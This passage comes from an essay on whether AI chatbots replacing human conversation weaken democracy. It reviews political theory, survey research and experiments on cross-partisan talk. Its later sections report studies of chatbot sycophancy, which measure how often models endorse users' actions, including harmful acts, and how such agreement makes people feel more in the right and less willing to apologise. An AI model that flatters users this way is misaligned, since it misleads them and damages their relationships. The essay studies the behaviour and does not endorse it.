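A citizen might also do without conversation by imagining what other people would say. Hannah Arendt comes close to allowing this in *Truth and Politics*. She describes political thought as "representative", meaning that I form an opinion by "making present to my mind the standpoints of those who are absent". A woman deciding how to vote on a tax to pay for care might consider it from the position of a childless neighbour, a paid carer and her brother. She asks what she herself would think in their place, without trying to feel what they feel or counting how many are in favour. For Arendt, the more positions the woman considers and the better she imagines them, the more valid her opinion becomes, provided she sets aside her private interests. Arendt writes that this kind of thinking is possible "even if I shun all company".

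Arendt does not want the thinker to reproduce other people's actual opinions, so her account is not refuted by the couples experiment by Eyal and colleagues, in which people who imagined their partner's views did worse than people who asked. But the woman can't think from her brother's position if she doesn't know that he is behind on his mortgage, and sooner or later someone has to tell her such things. Arendt cites Kant's view that taking away people's freedom to communicate their thoughts publicly also takes away their freedom to think, because we think correctly only in a kind of community with others. *Re-thinking Judgment and Opinion*, a study of her work, argues that for Arendt an opinion is also something people express aloud in the presence of others.

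In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that silencing an opinion does harm even if the opinion is false, because people understand the truth more clearly through "its collision with error". Someone who has never had to answer an objection may hold a true belief without knowing what supports it. *The Radical Potential of Listening* summarises Mill as saying that people can have only limited certainty in a belief, and that they gain it by confronting opposing ideas. Mill also insists that people should hear those ideas from someone who believes them, because a teacher who only reports an objection tends to present it weakly. If there is no real opponent, he advises people to imagine one and make the strongest arguments they can for that side, but he considers this second best.

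For Arendt, a citizen can form a sound opinion alone if she already knows enough about other people's lives. Mill thinks she usually needs someone to raise objections she would not have thought of and challenge her weak answers. Whether an AI could do this is a separate question. *The Radical Potential of Listening* faults Mill for valuing listening only as a route to truth, since a listener can come to understand people, or win their trust, without either side changing its mind. The woman might still want to keep her father at home after hearing about the mortgage, but she would no longer think her brother was simply greedy.

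### A complaint about a boss

A man packs orders in a warehouse on a shift of 20 people. His supervisor calls him in on his days off, and gives him the worst hours the following week if he refuses. The man assumes that the supervisor dislikes him. During a break he complains to a colleague, who replies that the supervisor does the same to her.

After her reply, both of them know that the calls may be a practice and not a grudge, though only he had asked. They may question a few others and discover that the calls go mainly to people on temporary contracts, which neither could have worked out alone. Two people can raise the matter with less risk than one. If they get nowhere, they can show a union official or a reporter a pattern, whereas a single complaint would have looked like a personality clash. Years later a legislature might debate how much notice employers must give before changing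 a shift. Most complaints go no further than the break room, but every later step here depends on two people finding out that they have the same problem.

The colleague might also have told him that the supervisor rings him because he once asked for extra hours. That small collision with error would have saved him from making a fool of himself. But she might instead have repeated everything to the supervisor.

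Suppose he tells a chatbot instead, late that night. It can explain his legal rights, help him keep a record of the calls and draft a polite letter, probably better than his colleague would. It might suggest asking whether the supervisor rings other people, which would lead him to the conversation in the break room. But it can't tell him that the supervisor rings his colleague too, because it doesn't know. She doesn't learn about his calls either. She may even be describing the same supervisor to the same chatbot at that moment, in which case one company holds both complaints and neither worker knows about the other's. He may also feel that he has dealt with the matter, as users of an affirming chatbot did to a slight degree in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

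A simple calculation shows how much replacement this process could withstand. Suppose that the supervisor treats six of the 20 workers this way, and that each of the six complains to one colleague chosen at random. Each has a 5 in 19 chance of choosing someone with the same problem, so the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (14/19)⁶ ≈ 84%

| How many of the six tell a colleague | Chance that at least two discover they share the problem |
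|---|---|
| 6 | 84% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 0 | 0% |

If one of the six confides only in a chatbot, a share that matches the upper end of the earlier estimate for average users, the chance barely falls. It falls steeply once most of them do. Real workers choose friends who have the same supervisor, which raises the chance, but some are too frightened to admit anything, which lowers it. Even so, overlapping conversations protect a group as long as most of its members still talk. Couriers who take their orders from an app and hardly ever meet have less of this protection because they have few conversations to begin with.

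### Rules and votes

Some scholars of democracy think private talk matters less than the workplace example suggests. In *Hvorfor samtalen ikke er demokratiets sjæl*, the Danish translation of an essay on why conversation is not the soul of democracy, Schudson distinguishes two ideals that admirers of conversation tend to blend, sociable and problem-solving conversation. People have sociable conversations for their own sake, and aristocrats were as good at them as democrats. People have problem-solving conversations to settle something, often with others who don't share their values, and these conversations are frequently uncomfortable. Schudson argues that rules and a public setting make talk serve democracy.

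Schudson's model is the convention that drafted the American constitution in 1787. While one delegate spoke, the others could not talk among themselves or read. Nobody could speak more than twice on a question without special permission, and any state could postpone a vote until the next day. The delegates refused to record how each man voted, partly because a man whose vote was on record would hesitate to change it. Schudson contrasts the convention with Mansbridge's fieldwork at town meetings in Vermont, where informal talk among neighbours had not given women an equal voice. Women were 49% of attendees but 29% of speakers. They made 8% of the major statements of opinion and began none of the ten controversial debates.

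Schudson also reverses the usual order of cause and effect. He thinks democratic institutions make private talk more democratic, as when a child asks "Why should I?" and the parent finds it harder to answer "Because I say so". If he is right, democracy could survive even if people talked much less at home, as long as its institutions held. But he still sees a need for private talk. People who largely agree can safely try out half-formed ideas on each other, which he thinks prepares them for the harder and equally necessary conversation with people who disagree. The two warehouse workers are preparing in this way for a meeting with their supervisor.

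Other sceptics doubt that citizens' talk matters much even when it follows rules. In 1925 the journalist Walter Lippmann called the public a phantom. In Calhoun's (2024) summary of his view, insiders do the real work of government, most people are bystanders, and elections are most useful as a check on abuses of power. The economist Joseph Schumpeter similarly defined democracy by the competition for votes. On this view, a government that makes care too expensive will lose the next election whether or not families discuss it.

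Mansbridge concedes part of this. She criticises Habermas and Arendt for leaving self-interest out of legitimate politics, and she defends bargaining and majority voting where interests really conflict. The warehouse company wants workers it can call in at short notice, its workers want to plan their weeks, and better conversation won't remove that conflict. But people can only bargain or vote over interests they recognise, so she thinks deliberation should clarify what people would want if they were fully informed, including about each other. A man who believes his supervisor simply dislikes him won't look for a party with a policy on working hours. Even in Lippmann's account, voters have to recognise an abuse before they can punish it.

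### What remains of premise 4

The sceptics and the systemic approach together refute the strong version of the premise, that a democracy's decisions can be only as well reasoned as its citizens' conversations. Good rules can improve poor discussion, votes can settle disagreements that discussion cannot, and organisations can collect much of what people no longer tell each other.

A narrower version of the argument holds up. Someone has to discover that a private trouble is shared, and people in the same position can often do this before any institution can. Unions, parties and reporters also look for such troubles, but they rely heavily on people who have already spoken up. The loss would therefore be greatest among people no organisation represents, such as the couriers or the daughters who look after their parents at home.

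The claim that citizens owe each other reasons also holds, but only for those who accept the deliberative account of legitimacy. Lippmann's followers can reject the claim without contradicting themselves. For those who accept the deliberative account, the most important conversations are with people who would bear the burden of what one wants. Democracy loses little when a chatbot replaces a chat with a sympathetic friend who has no stake in the matter, but it loses more when the chatbot replaces a conversation with a colleague on the same shift or a brother who would have to pay.

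## What talking with people who disagree does to citizens

Deliberative theorists expect citizens who talk with their political opponents to learn the other side's reasons, become more willing to respect its rights, and dislike it less. Since the 1990s, political scientists have tested each of these expectations and have also studied whether such talk makes people more or less likely to vote and campaign. The effects vary widely in size and in how long they last.

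### Whom people talk to about politics

Mutz (2002), in *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation*, used a telephone survey of 780 Americans conducted shortly before the 1996 presidential election. Respondents named up to three people they discussed politics with and answered five questions about how far they agreed with each. Her measure also included how often they talked about politics, since a friend with opposite views who never mentions politics doesn't expose them to political disagreement.

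Earlier researchers had inferred from people's backgrounds whether they heard opposing views. They assumed, for instance, that a Catholic businessman heard Democratic arguments from other Catholics and Republican ones from business associates, whether or not he discussed politics with either. Asking people directly is better, although they may misjudge their friends. When a similar survey in 1992 checked with the friends, 78% of people's answers about which candidate their friends supported were right.

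In 1996, most political talk in the United States took place between people who agreed. Mutz (2025), in *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere*, repeated that year's survey in 2020 with the same questions in the same order. On a scale from −3 (hearing almost only agreement) to +3 (hearing almost only disagreement), the average was around −1 or lower in both years. The average number of people Americans talked politics with rose from 1.66 to 2.01, and the share who talked politics with nobody fell from 24% to 13%. Nearly all the additional people they talked to agreed with them, while the number of opponents hardly changed.

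The number held steady even though many observers had expected growing hostility between the parties to drive opponents apart. Mutz argues that this is because people seldom choose conversations with opponents and instead run into them, most often at work. Online talk accounted for little of the change, since only 2% of the people named in 2020 came from social media or other online sources.

### Knowing the other side's reasons

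In another article from 2002, *Cross-cutting Social Networks*, Mutz used the 1996 survey to find out what people learn from those who disagree with them. Interviewers asked respondents for reasons for their own position on several controversies, then for reasons someone might hold the opposite one. Coders counted the legitimate reasons. People who heard more disagreement could give more reasons for the opposing side but not for their own, although Mill had expected objections to teach people the grounds of what they believe.

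Between 1996 and 2020, people became able to give many more reasons for their own positions but hardly any more for opposing ones, so the gap between the two more than doubled. They gave slightly fewer reasons for supporting the other side's presidential candidate, although they talked with opponents as much as before. Mutz suggests that some may have known reasons they were unwilling to admit. In both years the gap was widest among people who heard mostly agreement, and this link was stronger in 2020.

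People who are curious about their opponents may both seek them out and remember their reasons, so these surveys can't show that people learned those reasons through conversation. An experiment on learning facts was less encouraging. Braghieri, Schwardmann and Tripodi (2026), in *Talking Across the Aisle*, had Democrats and Republicans discuss policy-relevant facts over video. Participants had more to learn from members of the other party but learned less from them. Recordings showed that conversations within and between parties were very similar in content and tone, but participants trusted members of the other party less because they doubted how much those people knew.

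These findings are compatible, since someone can learn a reason without accepting the fact behind it. If the woman's brother tells her that he can't afford to keep their father at home, she learns why he wants to sell the house even if she thinks he is exaggerating. She can then state his reasons fairly, which meets the first criterion of healthy deliberation, but that alone won't help them agree on what care would cost. None of these studies measured how long people remember an opponent's reasons.

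### Tolerating people one dislikes

In this research, political tolerance means being willing to uphold the civil liberties of groups one dislikes. A tolerant person would let a movement hold a rally even if she detests its members and finds their views unreasonable. Tolerance can therefore survive in a country where the parties hate each other.

Mutz proposed two ways in which talking with opponents could increase tolerance. People might learn that the other side has reasons for its views, which makes those views seem less stupid or malicious. Or they might grow fond of someone who holds those views and become less willing to see people like her silenced, even if they never learn her reasons. The 1996 survey supported both. A brother and sister who quarrel but remain close could therefore become more tolerant even if neither follows the other's argument.

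She also ran a laboratory experiment that showed some participants arguments against their views and others arguments for them. The opposing arguments made people more tolerant only if they were already good at taking another's perspective. Premises 3 and 4 of the argument about AI may therefore interact. If people lost some of this skill, they might also gain less from the disagreements they still had.

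In the 2020 survey, tolerance was about 9% lower than in 1996, although Americans were talking to as many opponents as before. Mutz separated conversations with opponents from conversations with allies in the data from both years. The number of opponents a person talked to was a weak predictor of tolerance. The number of allies was a stronger one, and people who talked to many allies were less tolerant. Mutz now writes that her earlier emphasis on talk with opponents "appears to have been misplaced" and that the balance between the two kinds of conversation is what matters.

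Suppose a man discusses politics with one ally and one opponent, and then makes two more friends who share his views. He hears his opponent as often as before, but she is now one voice in four. He hears more reasons for his own side, and her reasons begin to look eccentric. But the causal order is uncertain, because intolerant people may surround themselves with allies. Two surveys 24 years apart also cannot separate the effect of conversation from everything else that happened to American politics in between. Mutz puts most of the blame on political leaders who stopped upholding democratic norms.

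### Disagreement and activism

Hearing political disagreement may also make people less likely to take part in politics. In the 1996 survey, people who heard more of it were less likely to say they would vote. In the 1992 survey, they were also less likely to take part in campaigns, for example by giving money or putting up a sign, and they decided later whom to vote for. These patterns held after Mutz allowed for interest in politics and strength of party loyalty.

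She considered two explanations for why people who hear both sides may stay out of politics. They may become ambivalent, with good and bad feelings about each candidate, or they may know what they think but fear offending friends who disagree. Accounting for ambivalence usually weakened the link only slightly. The link was much stronger among people who disliked face-to-face conflict, so worry about friendships seems to play a part as well as ambivalence.

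In *Hearing the Other Side* (2006), Mutz concluded that two democratic ideals conflict, because contact with opponents encourages tolerance and understanding, while the company of allies gives people the confidence to campaign. This complicates worries about AI and democracy, since a society whose citizens met less disagreement might have higher turnout and more volunteers, and so look healthier by the measures newspapers report after an election.

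Some theorists replied that the tension need not matter. According to Mutz (2013) in *Reflections On Hearing The Other Side, In Theory And In Practice*, Simone Chambers argued that a deliberative system can divide the work between open-minded citizens who listen and committed ones who campaign. Her argument applies the systemic approach to individuals. Mutz answers that the benefits of listening have no obvious way of reaching the activists, who have the influence. She thinks the division would be fair if the two roles fell to people at random, but activists and listeners differ in background and in what they want.

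Hélène Landemore doubted that partisan activism was worth protecting, and preferred citizens who form their own judgments to those who follow a party. Mutz finds this a strange position for a deliberative democrat, since people deliberate in order to influence one another. She adds that strong partisans are on average the best-informed voters and the best able to explain their positions. Mutz usefully warns against assuming that a healthy democracy can do without activism, but her argument doesn't show that activists have given the other side a fair hearing.

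Matthes, Knoll and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of cross-cutting exposure on political participation*, combined 48 studies of more than 70,000 people and found almost no correlation between exposure to disagreement and participation (.002, with a margin of error from −.04 to .05). Even at the edge of that range, exposure would account for only about a quarter of 1% of the differences in how active people are. The result was similar whether people met disagreement in conversation or in the media, and whether researchers used surveys or experiments.

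An average effect near zero could still include opposite effects in different people. *Hearing the Other Side Revisited* (2015) reports that among people whose closest friends and relatives shared their views, those who talked more with opponents also participated more. They may be able to argue with a colleague because they can count on their friends and family to agree with them.

The 2020 survey may explain why the original finding looked like an effect of disagreement. When Mutz counted allies and opponents separately, people with more allies were more likely to vote and to be active in other ways. The number of opponents made no significant difference to voting. Her original scale had combined the two, so a person with few allies looked much like a person with many opponents. On this evidence, talking less with opponents would not by itself turn more people into activists, but talking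 less with allies might reduce the number of activists.

### Disliking opponents less

The best experiments on conversation concern hostility between parties, which researchers usually measure by asking people how warmly they feel towards the other side on a scale from 0 to 100. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans they didn't know for video calls. In the first study, 478 people spent about 12 minutes describing their perfect day to each other. Everyone talked to a member of the other party, but the researchers told only some of them. Any difference between the groups therefore came from knowing that the partner belonged to the other party.

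Those who knew felt nine degrees warmer towards the other party's voters than those who did not, an effect of 0.34 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that this reversed about two decades of growing hostility. Those who knew also thought that the other party had more respect for theirs. Both effects had vanished three months later.

A second study, with 338 people, varied what they talked about:

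| Topic | Were people told their partner's party? | Change in warmth towards the other party |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect day | No | Comparison group |
| A perfect day | Yes | +0.41 standard deviations |
| Why each supports their own party | Yes | No significant change |
| What each dislikes about the other party | Yes | +0.15, not significant |

People who explained why they supported their own party felt much less listened to than the comparison group. Those who criticised the other party, however, came away more convinced that members of the two parties should talk to each other, perhaps because many Americans can agree with some complaints about their own side.

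Neither study found much change in the attitudes that matter most directly for democracy. People can like their opponents more and still want their own side to win unfairly. In the first study, Santoro and Broockman measured nine of these attitudes, including willingness to vote against a candidate of one's own party who broke democratic norms, and found no reliable improvement in any.

The volunteers were also unusual. Of the 4,506 people invited to the first study, 986 entered the chat room and 478 started a conversation. Some of the others had technical trouble or found no partner, but those who took part had all agreed to talk to a stranger on camera, and people who most dislike conflict might refuse to do that.

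#### Whether the topic matters

Other studies suggest that opponents need not avoid politics when they talk. Fang, Heuser and Stötzer (2023) studied a German programme that paired strangers to discuss divisive issues in person. People who met someone with opposing views did not move closer to those views but became less hostile to those who held them. People who met someone like-minded became more extreme.

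In Braghieri and colleagues' experiment, conversations about policy facts also reduced hostility, and the effect was still there three months later. The researchers disguised the follow-up survey, so participants had less reason to say what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. More emotionally engaged conversations had larger effects.

*The role of topic choice in cross-partisan conversations* addresses the dispute with a large experiment that varied how political the topics were and how much the participants disagreed. Some topics worked better than others, but neither factor explained why. Results varied far more between pairs discussing the same topic than between topics. Participants' reports suggest that listening, openness and perspective-taking mattered more, though people who enjoyed a conversation may remember their partner as a better listener for that reason.

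The conflict with Santoro and Broockman may be smaller than it looks. Asking someone what is good about his party encourages him to defend it. If he is asked about immigration or energy, he can find that he partly agrees with the other person, as members of the two parties often do on particular issues. In the experiment behind *We Need to Talk* (2021), mixed-party groups discussed an article about how much the parties have in common, and hostility fell substantially. More than 500 people from around Philadelphia took part in person, according to The Fulcrum. The results support political discussion, but the article may account for part of the drop in hostility.

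#### Conversations with lasting effects

Some conversations have longer-lasting effects. In deep canvassing, a trained canvasser visits a voter at home, asks for their opinion on an issue and listens without judging it. The two then share personal experiences, such as being treated as an outsider, and the canvasser asks the voter to think about the issue again with those experiences in mind. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported in 2016 that conversations of about ten minutes reduced Miami voters' prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

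Their later experiments compared this approach with ordinary argument. Canvassers who offered only arguments did not change voters' attitudes to unauthorized immigrants, while those who also exchanged stories changed them by about 0.08 standard deviations. The change lasted at least four months, even after voters returned to their usual company. It was roughly a quarter of the immediate effect in the perfect-day study, but it concerned a contested policy as well as feelings.

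Deep canvassing may also change the canvassers. Kalla and Broockman argue in *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists* that campaigns based on personal persuasion can make activists less hostile, because they have to listen to other people's views. If so, people can campaign for a cause and still learn by listening. But few people would have such conversations without an organisation to train and send them.

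Workshops intended to reduce hostility between the parties have also had lasting effects. EGAP's *Q&A with Members Series*, from a network of researchers who study governance, reports that the workshops' effects on attitudes faded somewhat, but an effect on behaviour lasted more than six months, through the start of the pandemic and a bitter presidential election. The researchers infer that people can sometimes change their minds about the other side without talking with it directly.

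The field is less encouraging overall than its best-known experiments. According to conference notes on the research blog snurb.info, an unfinished review of articles since 2010 found that 31% of the studies reported a direct reduction in polarization from exposure to opposing views, while 42% found no direct effect. The favourable results came mostly from surveys taken at a single moment. Experiments and studies that followed people over time more often found no effect, as one would expect if the survey results mainly reflect already tolerant people seeking out disagreement.

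#### Expecting the worst

People avoid talking with those who disagree with them partly because they expect the conversations to go worse than they do. In *Misplaced Divides?* (2024), the psychologists Kristina Wald, Michael Kardas and Nicholas Epley asked people to predict how a conversation about a divisive topic would go, then had them hold it. The conversations went better than predicted, especially when the partners disagreed. People underestimated how much common ground they would find and how much the back-and-forth of conversation would draw them together. Participants in *Talking Across the Aisle* preferred partners from their own party, but according to CIVICA, an alliance of European universities, they enjoyed conversations with the other party just as much.

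This weakens one defence of avoiding opponents, which is that people know from experience how badly such talks go. A person who avoids the conversation doesn't find out that she was wrong about how it would go. Still, these participants were talking to strangers who had no power over them. The woman and her brother have a house to divide and decades of grievances, and she may be right to fear that another call will end in shouting.

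### What organised deliberation adds

A deliberative poll gives people far more help than a phone call between strangers. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method to find out what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider an issue. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens and invite them to meet, usually for a weekend. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts who disagree with each other. At the end they take the survey again, and the organisers compare their answers with those of people who did not attend.

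In September 2019, an event called America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and became considerably less hostile to each other. For example, Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to enter legally fell from about 80% to about 40%. These changes are far larger than those from the short conversations.

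About a year after the deliberation, participants still voted differently from the comparison group. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater engagement with politics. That is hard to reconcile with the view that encountering disagreement makes people withdraw from politics. Perhaps people who dread conflict among friends can manage it among strangers, with a moderator, where disagreeing won't harm their personal relationships.

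Mutz doubts that such results show what talk between citizens can do. Participants also receive information, meet experts and enjoy being taken seriously, and any of these could change their minds. She points out that there is no agreement on what counts as success, since one person may see a change of opinion as learning and another may see it as pressure. Chance events early in a discussion can also change its direction, so another sample of the same public might reach a different conclusion.

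Less elaborate events may involve little argument. Adams (2013), in *Working Through Disagreement in Deliberative Forums*, examined transcripts of eight National Issues Forums, each with 14 to 24 participants who met for up to two hours. He found 37 disagreements, an average of fewer than five per forum. Fifteen were about facts, such as how much electricity plasma televisions use, and 22 were about policy. At one forum, a woman proposed admitting more immigrants, and another replied that population growth would cause serious problems. The second woman then mentioned taxes, the others took up that subject, and the first never got to answer.

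The participants held quite different views, so agreement does not explain why they seldom pursued their disagreements. Adams can't tell whether they were avoiding conflict or the conversation drifted, and in some cases the moderator moved it on. He counted only flatly incompatible positions stated within three comments of each other, which leaves out disagreements that were milder or slower to emerge. Still, if people seldom pursue a disagreement at an event held for that purpose, they probably do so even less at home. A decline in private conversation may therefore reduce argument less than people who value everyday talk expect.

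### How much a society would lose

The conversations that reduce hostility differ from those that teach people the other side's reasons. A person has to hear about immigration to learn why someone wants to cut it, but may come to dislike her less just by hearing about her perfect day, provided he knows how she votes. Emotional and reflective talk is more like the perfect-day conversation than a debate. If a man's colleague helps him through a divorce, and he knows that she votes for the other party, he may come to feel some of the goodwill that Santoro and Broockman measured, even if he and his colleague never mention a political issue.

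A rough calculation shows how much of this goodwill AI could remove. Suppose a citizen talks pleasantly with opponents so often that the nine-degree effect never has time to fade, and that it shrinks in proportion as such conversations become rarer. If AI replaced one in six of them, the upper end of the earlier estimate for average users, warmth towards the other party would fall by:

9 ÷ 6 = 1.5 degrees out of 100

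This estimate of the loss is high, since few people have so many friendly conversations with opponents. A heavy user who had that many and gave them all up would lose the full nine degrees. The effect lasted less than three months in the original study, so the loss would appear quickly, though resuming the conversations might also reverse it quickly.

Between 1996 and 2020, political talk among allies grew substantially, much else changed, and tolerance fell by 9%. Replacing a small share of personal conversations with AI seems unlikely to lower tolerance as much. No comparable estimate is possible for knowledge of the other side's reasons. Losing that knowledge may be more serious, because people can feel friendly towards opponents without knowing what those opponents would object to in a new law.

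The loss also depends on which conversations chatbots replace. People mostly encounter political opponents by chance, but they choose whom to confide in and tend to choose people like themselves. A chatbot is therefore more likely to replace a conversation with an ally than one with a colleague who disagrees. If the 2020 survey is a guide, fewer conversations with allies might make citizens slightly more tolerant and slightly less active, but only if the chatbot does not agree with them as steadily as their allies did.

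## What happens when the listener almost always agrees

Premise 5 is that talking to AI does not give people practice equivalent to talking with each other. The most direct evidence for it is about how often chatbots agree with users. People learn to disagree partly from others who tell them they are wrong, and chatbots do this less often than people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues measured how often chatbots take the user's side and tested how this affects people in a quarrel.

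### How often chatbots take the user's side

The researchers collected replies from 11 models, including systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used another language model to identify replies that explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, and replies that explicitly did not. The endorsement rate is the percentage of these replies that were affirming, so it excludes replies that took no position. If the woman who quarrelled with her brother writes that she has stopped answering his calls, a reply that she is right to protect her peace of mind would count as an endorsement, and a reply that she should ring him back would not.

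The models answered three sets of prompts:

- On 3,027 requests for personal advice, people who had replied to the same requests endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher on average.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is to blame for a conflict, the models sided with the author 51% of the time. The researchers had chosen only posts whose authors lost the vote.
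- On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as lying to an employer or forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The study's best-known result is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did. The 49% appears to be the average, in percentage points, of the three figures above, because a percentage increase from a rate of zero is undefined. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions described in the requests for advice, more than twice the human rate.

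Only the requests for advice allow a comparison of chatbots with people on an ordinary mix of cases. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because of how the researchers selected those posts. The people in the comparison were also online strangers, who can be blunt without consequences. A friend would probably take the woman's side more often than a stranger would, so the difference between a chatbot and the friend it replaces is probably smaller than 48 points.

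### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit readers had blamed in one of four conflicts. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions, then wrote to the other person in the conflict. In the third, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants in all three experiments rated how far they were "in the right" and how willing they were to apologise or try to improve matters.

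| Experiment | Participants | Effect of agreement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's supposed source | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which most resembles ordinary use. There, agreement raised people's sense of being right by about one point on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by half a point. In their letters, about 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

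The second experiment is the most informative about premise 5. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated the advice more highly. But the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make peace. The harm seems to come from agreement itself, which human friends can also give. On this evidence, a chatbot is worse for her than the friend only if it agrees more often or she turns to it more readily.

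These experiments measured what people intended to do after a single session, not whether they later apologised. They also had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much of the difference arose because agreement made people stubborn and how much because criticism made them contrite. Ibrahim and colleagues' one-conversation study of perspective-taking, which did use a neutral chatbot, suggests that criticism accounted for some of it. In that study, the affirming chatbot did not reduce perspective-taking or make people blame the other person more.

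### Agreement can still inform

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that agreeable chatbots moved people away from their first opinion in other kinds of decision. They asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest, how much money to share with a stranger and whether to support a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

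The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people who started out leaning in opposite directions made choices that were closer together after using it than people who decided alone did. The gap was smaller by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the gap would grow. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about as wide as among people who used no chatbot.

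Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the information in the replies. A chatbot that favours the user's side may still mention facts and objections the user had not considered, and users who expect flattery can discount it. Conlon and Schwardmann also criticise Cheng's experiments for comparing two kinds of AI reply without including a group that used no AI.

Their explanation fits a decision about investments better than a family quarrel. A chatbot has a lot of information about investing, but its only information about the brother is what his sister has typed. So the experiment is good evidence against the claim that agreeable AI always entrenches people in their views, but weaker evidence about personal conflicts.

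The same probably holds for politics, where a chatbot also has plenty of general information. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which standard chatbots did not change attitudes on four highly polarised issues. Chatbots instructed to agree or disagree sometimes changed them.

### Whether newer models agree less

Cheng's and Ibrahim's studies used models that are old by the standards of late 2026, but more recent measurements suggest that the problem remains. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the systems behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend in either direction since 2024.

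Researchers usually test models through the interfaces companies provide for software developers, but most people use an app or a website, where the company adds its own instructions. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared the two kinds of access for versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic reply were more than seven times as high. Earlier tests may therefore have understated how much chatbots agree with ordinary users.

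In one test, they took 1,000 conflicts, each written once from either side, and asked the models in separate conversations whether the writer was to blame. DeepSeek's consumer version cleared both parties in 43% of the conflicts and its developer version in 82%, a reversal of the general pattern. If the woman and her brother each told such a system about the care home, both might hear that they had done nothing wrong. If a mutual friend told them both that, they would soon find out. However, the models could give only a verdict, and a full reply might have included more about the other side.

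Anthropic's own figures look more reassuring. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), its automated audit rated Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.60 for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. But Anthropic defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and a reply that never mentions the brother's children can still avoid all three. Results also depend heavily on the test. Klem and Peters describe two tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other.

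### Three weeks of agreement

A chatbot that agrees too much might also change what people expect from each other. Compared with a listener that is available at any hour, seems to understand at once and has no troubles of its own, a friend who is busy, argues and wants to talk about her own week may come to seem like hard work. People might then get less practice at disagreeing, even if they could still do it well. Cheng and colleagues tested a different mechanism, and testing this one would require evidence from more than one session.

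Ibrahim and colleagues ran what they describe as the first experiment to follow the effects of sycophantic AI over time. They assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

By the end of the study, people with the affirming chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those with the neutral chatbot, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. If one person were picked at random from each group, the user of the affirming chatbot would be the less satisfied about 56% of the time. The groups did not differ in how much time they spent with others, so the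 affirming chatbot seems to have changed how people felt about that time.

The researchers favour the explanation that participants were comparing people with the chatbot. Participants who used the neutral chatbot rated people 0.56 points higher than the chatbot at understanding them. With the affirming chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. In the experiment with 592 people described earlier, users of the affirming chatbot also expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take slightly more effort.

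These effects are small, and three weeks is too short to show whether they would grow or fade. Four conversations a week is also far more than most people have. By the rough estimate given earlier, the average ChatGPT user has one personal conversation with it every 20 weeks, so the experiment is a better guide to heavy users than to typical ones. But the effects on the study's main outcomes were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, which suggests that good friends offer little protection. Intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong, is more closely related to disagreement skills than satisfaction is, and the researchers found no change in it.

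### How users describe the change

Interviews with heavy users fit the idea of changed expectations but also complicate it. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who had formed romantic relationships with AI companions, and most also shared parts of their chat histories. One man said he now wished for a partner who was "a little more obedient". Another said that treating his companion as a perfect model made people's faults easier to see. A woman who turned to her companion first for emotional support had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend.

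Others had raised their expectations in ways that sound healthy. One woman realised her former boyfriend had never listened to her and decided to look for someone who would. She had also learned to say when she was upset instead of letting her anger build up. Another woman described her companion as a trial run that gave her the confidence to make friends at college.

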